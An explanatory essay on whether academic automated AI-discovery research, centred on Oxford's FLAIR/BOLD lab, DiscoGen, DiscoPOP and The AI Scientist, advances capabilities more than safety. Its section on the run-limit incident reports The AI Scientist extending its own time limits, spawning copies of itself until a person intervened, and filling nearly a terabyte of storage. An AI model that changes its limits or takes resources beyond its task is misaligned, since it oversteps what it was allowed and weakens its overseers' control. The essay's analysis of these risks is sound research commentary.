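# Does academic research on automated AI discovery speed up capabilities more than safety?

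## The research, the Oxford lab and the question

Automated AI discovery is research in which AI systems do part of the work of inventing better AI. It is part of machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Machine-learning researchers have long let computers adjust the settings of methods that humans designed. In automated discovery, the computer proposes the method, and some systems also choose the question, run the experiment and write the paper. Universities and companies both build such systems. The best-known British group doing this work is Jakob Foerster's laboratory at the University of Oxford, which became part of a new national lab in June 2026.

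The work matters to AI safety because a system that improves AI might eventually improve itself, perhaps faster than people could learn to control it. The same system might also find better ways to control AI. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger.

### Algorithm discovery and research pipelines

Algorithm discovery means using search, learning or a language model to invent parts of a learning algorithm. These parts include the loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model's answers are during training, and the optimiser, the rule that uses those scores to adjust the model's internal numbers.

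Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*. A language model that can write and run code has to devise a new loss function for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. It drafts a function, trains a classifier with it on two standard picture collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and revises the code based on the scores. The researchers then use the finished function to train a fresh classifier on CIFAR-100, a third collection that played no part in the design. The first two collections are the meta-training problems and the third is the meta-test. The meta-test is needed to tell whether the loss function is good or just happens to suit ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Goldie and colleagues call the system that devises the function an algorithm discovery agent, or discovery agent.

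Algorithm discovery does not require a language model. In earlier work, researchers trained a small neural network to act as the optimiser or the loss function, or used a program to evolve formulas. Algorithm discovery also differs from most automated machine learning, an established field in which software fits human-designed methods to new data. Goldie and colleagues describe algorithm discovery as having the inverse goal, because it aims to produce the method itself.

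A research pipeline automates several stages of research, from the idea through the experiment to the written paper. The AI Scientist (2024), the standard example, uses language models to propose an idea in machine learning, write the code, run the tests and draft a paper on the results. Foerster supervised it jointly with Jeff Clune and David Ha, and Chris Lu, one of its three lead authors, had started his doctorate in Foerster's lab in October 2021.

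In practice, the two differ in how much a person decides in advance. In the image-classifier example, a person has already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success, and the agent may change only certain files. A research pipeline can choose its own problem within the field its builders set. The boundary is not sharp, because other groups automate a single stage, such as proposing ideas or judging finished papers, and leave the rest to people.

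### FLAIR and BOLD

Foerster's group was the Foerster Lab for AI Research, or FLAIR, in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, and automated discovery was only part of its work. Foerster made his name in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world. He also developed the problem of zero-shot coordination, where an AI system has to cooperate with a partner it has never trained with. His staff profile, the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster*, lists the lab's focus as "safe and scalable machine learning methods", along with the foundations of meta-learning and multi-agent learning. Algorithm discovery grew out of meta-learning, an older line of research on learning how to learn. The introduction to Cashin-Garbutt's (2025) interview with Foerster, *Deep RL and the future of AI*, adds environment discovery, the automatic search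 for new worlds in which to train an agent.

On 23 June 2026 the British government announced two publicly funded AI labs, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* records. University College London (UCL) leads one, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab. Oxford leads the other, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, or BOLD, with Foerster as founding director. Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, in *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*, names the five groups that BOLD joins into a single lab:

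- FLAIR, at Oxford
- WhiRL, Shimon Whiteson's reinforcement-learning group, also at Oxford
- DARK (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge), at UCL, where Tim Rocktäschel is a principal investigator
- LASP, Laura Toni's group at UCL
- AIRL, Antoine Cully's robotics group at Imperial College London

The University of Oxford announced in *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* that the academic leads would "combine their individual labs" and run BOLD as one entity. BOLD is only a few months old, so most of the evidence about how the Oxford researchers' work affects capabilities and safety comes from papers they wrote before the merger. Goldie and colleagues' paper, which Foerster and Whiteson supervised with Roberta Raileanu of UCL, dates from March 2026.

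BOLD is a six-year programme with £30 million in public funding, according to Ntumba in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*. Most of that money is still conditional. UKRI, the national research funder, says the two labs share "up to" £60 million. Each receives about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. UKRI's original call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, dates from when it planned one lab instead of two. In that call, UKRI aimed to confirm the result of the review by the start of February 2027, with a five-year grant to follow that May.

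BOLD plans to begin with 12 fellows, established researchers with their own programmes, and 18 PhD students. They would join a combined staff of more than 80 researchers, according to the fellowship advertisement from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. The fellowships last 12 months. The advertisement also offers 3 million hours of processor time on Isambard, a public supercomputer, over the first year and a half, which is roughly what 230 specialised AI chips would deliver running day and night. BOLD hopes to reach the equivalent of 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about twenty times as much, with help from industry and government. The chipmaker AMD plans to offer up to £5 million in support, according to ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*.

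The research programme has three parts. In "Beyond backpropagation", BOLD is looking for ways to train AI that need less computing power, memory and energy than backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each number inside a neural network contributed to an error. "Human-centric learning and discovery" covers AI systems that work with people, including "co-scientists" that help a research team generate ideas and test hypotheses. "Embodied learning" covers robots that must learn from limited data using the computer they carry.

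Two of the pillars relate to automated AI research, though none is named after it. A co-scientist does some of the jobs of a research pipeline, with people still on the team. Under the first pillar, researchers seek the kind of result that algorithm discovery is meant to produce, whether a human or a discovery agent finds it. A cheaper training method would also matter well beyond Oxford, because any developer could use it to train a more capable model on the same budget.

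BOLD has promised to openly release its model-training software, model weights, benchmarks and evaluation data. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. UKRI expects data, code and implementation from the award to be "as open as possible". It also requires the lab to build what it calls responsible innovation into its work, with attention to bias, privacy, security and ethics where appropriate. Open release means that the lab cannot choose who benefits. A university safety group and a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) can both pick up a new training method on the day it comes out.

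### Open-endedness and recursive self-improvement

The "open-ended" in BOLD's name refers to open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and learnable things without a fixed end goal. The usual example is biological evolution, which has produced new organisms for billions of years without a target. In *Workshop on Agent Learning in Open-Endedness*, Jiang, Parker-Holder and colleagues described the aim as a system that generates "endless, meaningful novelty" and called building one an open problem. Foerster and Rocktäschel helped to organise the workshop. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), Minqi Jiang, Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette argued that learning processes which continually discover and solve new problems offer a promising path to more general intelligence.

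Recursive self-improvement is different from algorithm discovery, though the two often overlap. It means AI systems improving the process that builds AI, so that each generation helps make the next one better. For example, a language model might find a better optimiser for training language models. Engineers use it to train the next model, which is better at research and finds a further improvement, and so on. This cycle depends on discoveries improving the systems that make them. A new loss function for classifying images may be a real discovery and still leave the language model that wrote it no better at research. Algorithm discovery can therefore contribute to recursive self-improvement without being an instance of it.

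Open-endedness matters because a self-improving system needs new problems to practise on. A discovery agent trained on a short list of problems overfits to them. Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen, a program that can generate billions of different algorithm-discovery tasks, partly to remove this obstacle. They write that recursive self-improvement relies on a supply of new and interesting tasks of varying difficulty. For future research, they also propose letting agents rebuild their own scaffolds, the surrounding code that gives a language model its tools and instructions. They think such agents could run "near-indefinitely" and might become superhuman at discovering algorithms. In the experiment they ran, a second language model rewrote the agent's written instructions up to 30 times, and the model inside the agent stayed the same.

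Researchers in this field, as well as its critics, have linked it to self-improving AI. The University of Cambridge's notice for a seminar by Rocktäschel, *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, describes work with large language models towards "AI that can improve itself", and names AI safety among the applications. Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman observed in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that machine learning was already beginning to take over tasks that its researchers used to do, such as designing neural network architectures. Their subject was the safety of open-ended systems. Safety is difficult here because these systems are meant to produce things that nobody specified, so nobody can check the results in advance.

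### Capability research, safety research and work that is both

Capability research lets AI systems do more, or do the same things at lower cost. Safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm, for instance by testing what a model will do, removing dangerous knowledge from it or keeping it under human control. Plenty of work is only one or the other. Developing a faster optimiser, for example, is capability research even if its inventors care about safety.

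Some work fits both capabilities and safety. Zero-shot coordination makes an AI system more useful by allowing it to help people it has never met, and Oxford's profile of Foerster also presents it as a step towards safe cooperation between humans and AI. DiscoGen is harder to classify. One of its 14 fields of tasks is unlearning, in which an algorithm makes a trained model lose particular knowledge or behaviour, but most of the others are ordinary machine learning, such as language modelling and reinforcement learning. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that DiscoGen speeds up the development of algorithms that others could apply to harmful data, and they propose safety tasks such as unlearning as a counter-measure to the software's risks. Counting fields would not settle whether DiscoGen helps safety more than capabilities, because one good unlearning method might matter more than a dozen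 small gains elsewhere, or might have no practical effect.

### The question

Labels and intentions are therefore a poor guide, and the comparison has to be about time. Academic research on automated discovery changes when new capabilities and the safety methods for dealing with them arrive, and the question is which it brings forward more.

Suppose people need a particular safety method for a dangerous capability, such as AI that can keep improving itself with little human help. The safety margin is how long before the capability arrives the method is ready, and it is negative if the method comes too late. If academic research brings the capability forward by c months and the method forward by s months, the margin changes by s − c months. As a hypothetical example, suppose the method would have been ready six months before the capability. If the research brings the capability forward by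 three months and the method by one, the margin shrinks to four months. If it brings the capability forward by one month and the method by three, the margin grows to eight.

Both c and s are counterfactual advances, meaning how much earlier a result arrives because a given group did the work. If a company would have found the same optimiser two months later, the academic discovery counts for two months at most, however important the optimiser is. This is awkward for BOLD, because UKRI wants the lab to "shape the trajectory of AI model development" in areas that commercial labs are not pursuing. Companies would be slowest to reach results in those areas by themselves, so a success there could have a large counterfactual advance, for capabilities or for safety.

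Whether AI progress is good is a separate question. Someone who wants advanced AI as soon as possible and someone who never wants it can agree on the values of c and s but disagree about what universities should do. The comparison also excludes the benefits BOLD hopes to bring to medicine, transport or education, although a full judgement of whether the lab is worth funding would include them.

One answer is that academic work on automated discovery brings self-improving AI closer more than it helps safety, because companies with far more computing power can use the openly published tools, while the safety methods it produces are fewer and arrive later. The opposite answer is that universities barely speed up an industry that is already automating its own research. On this view, their open tools, which leave people in charge of the problem, give safety researchers methods and insight they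 would otherwise get late or not at all. Critics who lean towards the first answer have mostly written about the field as a whole or about The AI Scientist, and seldom about the Oxford lab.

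## How systems discover new learning algorithms

Both answers depend on how well automated discovery works, which the Oxford group's papers describe in detail. Between 2022 and 2026, its researchers went from evolving small neural networks to giving language models a set of code files to edit. Throughout, the basic arrangement was one loop running inside another.

### One loop inside another

The inner loop is ordinary training. A model starts with random weights, and a learning algorithm adjusts them step by step until the training budget runs out. The outer loop improves the learning algorithm by scoring the trained model, changing the algorithm based on the score, and running the inner loop again with a fresh model.

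This is a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. Let φ stand for the learning algorithm, which might be a piece of code or the numbers inside a small neural network. Let θ(φ) stand for the weights that a model has after K steps of training with φ. The two levels are then:

- Inner level: θ(φ) = the result of training a model for K steps with algorithm φ
- Outer level: find the φ that maximises F(φ) = E[score of θ(φ)]

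The E stands for an average over the randomness in training, since two runs with the same algorithm can produce different results. In the image classifier example, φ is the code of the loss function, θ(φ) is the classifier trained with it, and the score is that classifier's accuracy on new pictures.

The outer level is expensive, because finding out F(φ) for even one algorithm takes a complete training run. It is also hard to know in which direction to change φ. Within the inner loop, backpropagation answers that question for every weight. Researchers can extend the calculation to the outer loop by tracing the effect of φ through each training step, but they usually have to cut the trace short, which biases the result. A cruder method called evolution strategies avoids the calculation altogether. The program makes n copies of φ, adds different random noise εᵢ to each copy, trains a model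 with each one and moves φ towards the noise that scored well. The direction of the move is

(1/nσ) × Σ F(φ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where σ sets the size of the noise. On average this improves the score, even though nobody has worked out why one copy did better than another.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues applied evolution strategies to reinforcement learning. An agent's policy gives a probability to every action it could take in a situation. Training makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. Large changes can ruin a working policy, so most algorithms limit them.

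Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, uses a cut-off to limit how much each update changes the policy. PPO adjusts the policy to raise the average of r × A, where r is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average. Once r has moved past a limit, commonly 20%, in the direction that raises r × A, moving it further brings no gain.

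Jakub Kuba, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Foerster had shown earlier that year, in *Mirror Learning* (2022), that PPO belongs to an infinite family of algorithms. Each maximises the average of r × A minus a penalty for changing the policy, f(r, A), called the drift function. If f is never negative, and both f and its slope are zero at r = 1, the new policy is never worse than the old one and the process converges on the best possible policy. The proof assumes that every update finds the exact maximum, which a neural network only approximates. Still, the theorem defined a space of algorithms that were all sound in principle, so the researchers only had to use the outer loop to look for one that performed well.

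Lu and colleagues used a small neural network as f and started it close to PPO's penalty. They ran the outer loop for 672 generations of 32 candidates, using each candidate to train a simulated four-legged robot called Ant for 30 million time steps. The total of about 21,500 complete training runs took two days on one machine with four graphics processors.

The researchers then plotted what the network had learned and wrote a formula with the same main features, which they named Discovered Policy Optimisation:

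- if A ≥ 0: f = ReLU[(r − 1)A − α tanh((r − 1)A/α)], with α = 2
- if A < 0: f = ReLU[log(r)A − β tanh(log(r)A/β)], with β = 0.6

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 as x grows, so the penalty is almost zero for small changes and increases for larger ones. If an action has an advantage of 1 and its probability doubles, the formula still leaves 79% of the original incentive to raise it further, whereas PPO would have removed the incentive once the probability had risen by 20%. For an action with an advantage of −1, the formula pushes the probability down to about 56% of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls further. An agent trained this way therefore keeps trying actions that currently look poor. Researchers often encourage such exploration by adding a separate bonus to the objective, but the penalty discovered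 by the search encourages it without one.

The search had used only the Ant environment, but the network and the formula both beat PPO in most of the simulated-robot environments the researchers tried, without retuning. Lu and colleagues warn that the search may have overfitted to details of the PPO code they built on. When they removed the head start and made a network learn the penalty from scratch, it rediscovered part of PPO's cut-off but did much worse overall, despite two days of meta-training on 350 of Google's AI chips. The success therefore owed a lot to people, who supplied the starting algorithm and the theorem and then derived a formula from the finished network.

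### Language models that write loss functions

Two years later, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to run the outer loop. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote loss functions for training other language models. The loss functions were for preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people preferred. Developers use it to make models more helpful and to keep them from giving harmful answers.

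The standard method, Direct Preference Optimization, compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training began. It measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer:

ρ = log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives to it. ρ starts at zero and rises as the model comes to favour preferred answers. The loss is log(1 + exp(−βρ)), which falls as ρ rises. β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Many other functions of βρ could serve as the loss, and people had tried only a few.

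The researchers first showed GPT-4 the code and scores of several known loss functions, and GPT-4 wrote a new one. A program checked that the code ran and, if it did not, sent GPT-4 the error message for another attempt. In the inner loop, the researchers used each working function to train a version of Gemma, a Google model with 7 billion parameters. They scored the trained model on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that GPT-4 also judges, and gave GPT-4 the score before asking for the next function. They evaluated about 100 functions. In a smaller trial on image classification, GPT-4 built on its earlier proposals. It adjusted a softened version of the standard loss, switched to squared error, and then combined the two, which worked better than either alone.

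Lu and colleagues singled out one loss function and called it DiscoPOP, for Discovered Preference Optimization:

loss = (1 − w) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w × exp(−βρ), where w = σ(βρ/τ) and τ = 0.05

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a weight w between 0 and 1. While the model still favours rejected answers, w is near 0 and the loss is almost the same as in Direct Preference Optimization. As the model comes to favour the preferred answers, w rises and the exponential part makes up more of the loss.

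| Test | DiscoPOP | Direct Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 (the test used in the search) | 7.916 | 7.888 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate against GPT-4 | 13.21% | 11.23% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length | 14.78% | 12.81% |
| Reddit summaries, win rate against human-preferred summaries | 87.63% | 88.27% |
| Reddit summaries, corrected for length | 81.88% | 82.82% |

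The gains are small. The uncorrected AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of about one percentage point, so luck may explain part of the lead. A publicly released model trained with Direct Preference Optimization scored 14.73% on the length-corrected version, almost level with DiscoPOP. DiscoPOP came slightly behind on the Reddit summaries.

The way the researchers chose DiscoPOP also complicates the comparison. It ranked sixth on MT-Bench among the seven discovered functions they listed, but they picked it because it did consistently well on the other tests, so those tests are not a clean meta-test. The function that ranked first on MT-Bench, with a score of 7.978, did badly elsewhere. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with it beat the untuned starting model in 72% of comparisons, against 79% for the model trained with Direct Preference Optimization. The outer loop had apparently found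 a function that suited MT-Bench in particular.

DiscoPOP was also unreliable at some values of β other than 0.05, the value used throughout the search. In a task of writing positive film reviews, training broke down when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. Lu and colleagues suspect that the loss function has a dip on the side where the model favours rejected answers, and that training settled there.

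DiscoPOP's search tested candidate loss functions directly on language models, which they were meant to train. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead developed a loss function in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and then transferred it to language models. This method relies on transfer between the two settings, and it avoids training a language model for every candidate.

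Lu and colleagues call their work a "small step towards code-level self-improvement" and suggest that the trained models could write the next loss functions themselves. In the experiment, however, GPT-4 invented the loss functions and they improved only a much smaller model, so GPT-4 was no better at inventing them afterwards.

### Which search method works best

By 2025 researchers had several ways to run the outer loop but had rarely compared them. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on different parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, including several optimisers and the drift function from 2022. They tried evolution, the DiscoPOP approach with o3-mini (an OpenAI reasoning model), and distillation, in which a new network or a formula learns to imitate an algorithm that an earlier search found.

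Language models needed few trials, as long as they started from a good algorithm. A search with a language model usually tests tens of candidates. Evolving formulas directly can take thousands, and the search behind the Lion optimiser evaluated 30,000 in a single run. That is practical when each test is quick, but reinforcement learning needs a computationally intensive simulation for every test, so Goldie and colleagues left direct evolution out of their experiments. Distilling a learned algorithm into a second neural network sometimes improved it without any new simulation. Distilling into a formula worked poorly for algorithms that take many inputs or keep a memory of earlier steps.

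Goldie and colleagues concluded that many discovery systems would benefit from including a language model. The choice of discovery method matters partly because some meta-learning experiments have used thousands of chip-months of computing. It also affects whether people can understand the result. A formula or a page of code is easier to analyse than a neural network, and the researchers note that this helps in judging whether an algorithm is safe.

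### DiscoGen and the third loop

In all of this work, people designed the discovery system and then left it alone. DiscoGen, which Goldie and colleagues released in 2026, is a tool for improving the discovery system too. The inner loop still trains a model, and the outer loop is now the discovery agent at work on an algorithm. A third loop around both of them changes the agent. If ψ stands for the agent, including its instructions, its tools and the weights of its language model, and φ(ψ, T) is the algorithm that it produces on task T, the third level is:

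- Agent level: find the ψ that maximises E[meta-test score of φ(ψ, T)], averaged over many tasks T

Earlier collections of tasks were too small for this, with between 7 and 75 tasks each, all made by hand. They also tended to test an algorithm on the same data the agent had used to develop it.

DiscoGen assembles its tasks from parts. For each of the 14 fields, people divided standard code into modules, such as the loss function, the optimiser and the network design. The program then decides which modules the agent may rewrite, which datasets it may experiment on, and which ones to hold back for the meta-test. It creates the meta-test files only after the agent has finished, and it overwrites everything except the editable modules, which makes cheating harder. In a field with m modules, d datasets and b backends (alternative versions of the underlying code), the number of possible tasks is

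N = 2 × 3 × b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The 2 is the number of ways the editable modules can start, either empty or with standard code. The 3 is the number of possible goals, which are performance, speed and low energy use. Each module is either editable or fixed, which gives 2ᵐ combinations, minus the one that leaves the agent nothing to edit. Each dataset can go into meta-training, the meta-test or neither, which gives 3ᵈ arrangements. The formula subtracts the 2ᵈ arrangements with no meta-training data and the 2ᵈ with no meta-test data, then adds 1 because it has subtracted the arrangement with no data in either twice.

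Language modelling has 3 modules, 4 datasets and 2 backends. The modules give 7 combinations (8 − 1) and the datasets give 50 (81 − 32 + 1), so the field contains 4,200 tasks (2 × 3 × 2 × 7 × 50).

The 14 fields together have about 99 billion tasks. Multi-agent reinforcement learning accounts for 98% of them because it has 17 datasets, while the median field has about 60,000 tasks. The total is a poor measure of variety, since many tasks differ only in which datasets are used for meta-training and which for meta-testing. That difference still matters, because Goldie and colleagues found that switching from the meta-training data to the meta-test data often changed which agent's algorithm performed best.

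### How well the agents did

Goldie and colleagues tested agents on a small fixed set of tasks called DiscoBench. Each field has one task for every module and another in which the agent must write all the modules at once. They ran the same agent software with three language models with public weights: DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral's Devstral 2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Each model had three attempts at every task, with a limit of 24 hours and 80 actions, or 100 actions when it had to write every module. All the editable modules started empty. They compared the results with the standard human-written code for the same modules.

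An attempt counted as a success if it produced a valid algorithm, even a poor one. The researchers measured quality with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning a single comparison.

| | Success, one module | Success, all modules | Elo, meta-training | Elo, meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written baseline | – | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 1031 | 998 |
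| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 892 | 931 |

These ratings imply that the baseline would beat DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest of the three, in about 64% of comparisons on data the agent had worked with and about 70% on unseen data. The wider gap on unseen data suggests that the agents were overfitting to the data they had.

Most failures came from syntax errors or from code that worked only on the meta-training data, such as code that fixed the data's dimensions in advance. The agents were more often inconsistent than incapable. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, produced at least one valid algorithm in three attempts on 89% of the single-module tasks. Even after the researchers repeated most of these tasks until each model had three valid algorithms, the baseline led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 155 points on the meta-test. The agents could have matched the baseline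 by writing out the well-known standard method.

As in the earlier work, a human-made starting point helped. In a selection of the faster fields, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 75% to 92% when it started from standard code instead of empty files, though its algorithms then often stayed close to the original. In one field, the researchers tried all 63 combinations of six modules that the system could edit, and success became rarer as the number of editable modules grew.

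Goldie and colleagues describe two discoveries that worked especially well on unseen data. One is a loss function for language models that borrows a technique from face recognition, then adds one term that encourages confident predictions and another that discourages them. It scored close to the best result in both meta-training and meta-test. The other is a network for simple video games that processes the screen along two parallel paths. Both discoveries combine known parts in an unusual way. The researchers picked them by hand, so they show what the agents could do on a good run but are limited evidence of how the agents typically perform.

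These results don't show the upper limit of what frontier models can do in late 2026. All three models tested date from 2025, and the researchers chose open models for cost and reproducibility. Developers have since released much stronger models, and companies run their own discovery systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Future DiscoBench scores will also need careful interpretation, because the tasks are now public and new models may have seen them in training. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version to address this.

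The results suggest that the algorithms these agents have found so far have done little to advance either capabilities or safety. They usually perform worse than textbook methods, so they will not change how companies train their models. DiscoGen itself may matter more, because anyone with a better language model can use it.

### Improving the agent itself

Goldie and colleagues ran a simple form of the third loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, rewrote the DeepSeek agent's instructions over 30 rounds and received the agent's score each time. The agent practised either on a single task for all 30 rounds or on 5, 10 or 30 tasks in turn. The researchers excluded four fields from this practice to test whether any improvement would carry over to them.

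Tuning the instructions on more tasks improved them. On new tasks from the fields used in tuning, the meta-test rating was 965 after tuning on one task, 978 after 5, 991 after 10 and 1067 after 30. In the four fields not used in tuning, the corresponding ratings were 983, 994, 1000 and 1024. The uncertainty ranges for 1 and 30 tasks overlap in these four fields, so the evidence that the improvement transfers to them is weaker. Scores on the meta-training data had no consistent trend, so they would not have revealed the improvement on their own.

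These ratings compare the four sets of instructions with one another, so they average about 1000. They are on a different scale from the DiscoBench ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning brought the agent any closer to the human-written baseline.

The project needed about 35,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, including development, and about $1,600 in language model fees. With an open model, the fees for a single task are between 10 and 50 cents, and many of the fields run on consumer graphics cards. A university safety group could afford to use DiscoGen. A frontier developer could run the third loop for far longer than the Oxford researchers did, with a stronger model inside the agent.

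Goldie and colleagues describe rewriting instructions as a limited form of training and call changes to the scaffold or the weights an obvious next step. Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, which have plenty of problems with checkable answers. DiscoGen could supply such problems for algorithm discovery. The agent would attempt a task, and training would adjust the language model's weights using the meta-test score of the agent's algorithm as the reward. The researchers also propose an automatic curriculum of tasks that are hard but still learnable, and a model that predicts how well an algorithm will perform, so that the agent can skip many of the compute-heavy inner loops. Together with agents that rebuild their own scaffolds, these proposals amount to a programme for self-improving discovery agents, though the paper has no experiments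 on any of them.

In the paper's impact statement, Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that improving the agents that discover algorithms could have a larger effect than discovering one particular algorithm, which has a limited effect. Their main defence is that the agents are specialists, confined to the problem and files that people give them. They do not believe that DiscoGen's present fields could produce an unsafe task. They argue that it is safer to build an agent that is superhuman at one job than a poorly understood general superintelligence. They also hope that an open tool will make this research more feasible outside the frontier developers.

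The experiments do not test whether an agent trained on DiscoGen would remain a specialist. They changed only the agent's instructions, so the language model could not have become more capable at anything else, as it might if its weights were trained. The instructions developed from practice on a single task were mostly about one video game, Breakout, while those developed from 30 tasks gave broad advice on discovery and machine learning. The restriction on files limits only what the agent can change during a task, not what people do with the algorithm afterwards.

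## How automated research pipelines work and where they fail

Unlike DiscoGen's agents, research pipelines also have to find the question and write up the answer. A pipeline that could do all this without people would speed up both capabilities and safety research, so it matters which stages today's systems can handle.

### The AI Scientist, stage by stage

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) presented a pipeline that runs from a list of ideas to a reviewed paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed it with Foerster's lab and the University of British Columbia. People supply a template (a short program that trains a small model), a blank paper layout, and one or two example ideas. The researchers made three templates. One trained models that generate simple two-dimensional shapes, and another trained small language models. The third was for studying grokking, in which a network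 suddenly starts to perform well on new examples long after it has memorised its training data.

A language model first proposes research ideas one at a time, with its earlier proposals as context. For each idea, it writes an experiment plan and rates the idea's interest, novelty and feasibility. The program then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops any idea that is too close to published work.

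A coding assistant called Aider plans up to five experiments and edits the template for them, and the program runs them in order. If one crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. After each experiment, it takes notes on the results and can change the plan for the next one. Aider then writes the paper section by section from its notes and plots, with up to 20 rounds of searching for related work.

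Finally, GPT-4o grades the paper using the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues tested this automated reviewer on 500 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in a separate NeurIPS study. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good papers a reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

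Lu and colleagues put the cost at under $15 a paper, but this depends on the language model. Across the three templates, Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned 154 ideas into 83 papers for about $750, or $9 each. GPT-4o completed only 45 papers from the same number of ideas, at about $20 each. These figures count all finished papers, including any with wrong results. Some of the language-modelling ideas, for example, leaked information about the text the model was supposed to predict, which made the model look better than it was. Lu and colleagues advise checking the code by hand and treating the papers as hints of promising ideas. Paying someone to do this could easily cost more than generating the paper.

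The design includes a loop in which reviews of finished papers inform the next ideas. In the experiments, however, the researchers generated ideas without waiting for the reviews so that they could test more in parallel. New ideas therefore drew on earlier ideas but not on what the experiments had found. The findings also did not improve the language models that ran the pipeline. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune still described agents that build on their own discoveries as a subject for further research.

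### The run-limit incident

Letting the pipeline edit code caused some problems. When experiments ran over their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In one run it kept starting new copies of its program until a person intervened, and in another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), saw these episodes as a small example of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as more resources and fewer restrictions. He considered the incidents harmless and was glad to have an early example. But he objected that the researchers had let a model write and run code without isolating it, and had then treated the results as a funny story. He criticized the system and Sakana AI, and did not discuss the Oxford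 lab.

Lu and colleagues admitted in their 2024 paper that their version of the pipeline had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little separated its code from the rest of the computer. They wrote that getting round an experimenter's limits could have implications for AI safety, and they recommended running the system in a sealed container, with a cap on storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar. They also saw some benefit in the lack of restrictions, because the pipeline had repaired a mistake they had made in a template. A later retelling, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), describes the environment as a controlled sandbox. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, which is the better source because the researchers were describing a weakness in their own system.

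Some commenters on Mowshowitz's post disputed his interpretation. One examined the released code and found no instruction to leave the time limit alone. The limit also seemed to be in the experiment file, which the model was supposed to edit. On this account, an ambiguous instruction caused the extra copies. The evidence is incomplete, because the published screenshots match nothing in the released logs. Another commenter also suspected a misunderstanding, but pointed out that the behaviour is still misaligned if the model removes a human-made barrier without understanding its purpose.

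The incident is therefore weak evidence that the model was seeking resources, and better evidence that limits must be kept where the agent cannot change them. An agent can change a limit in any file it is free to edit, whether deliberately or by accident.

### The version published in 2026

Mowshowitz had also asked why the researchers did not submit the papers to a conference if their automated reviewer rated some of them so highly. They later did so. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March, describes the trial and a new version of the pipeline that needs no template.

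The new version writes its own starting code. It first gets a prototype working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see which matter. In each phase, it tries many variants of the code, and a language model picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next phase.

The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored an average of 6.33, above the workshop's usual threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

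People selected the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues argue that this only saved money, since the pipeline would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. But someone would then have had to find those three among the rest.

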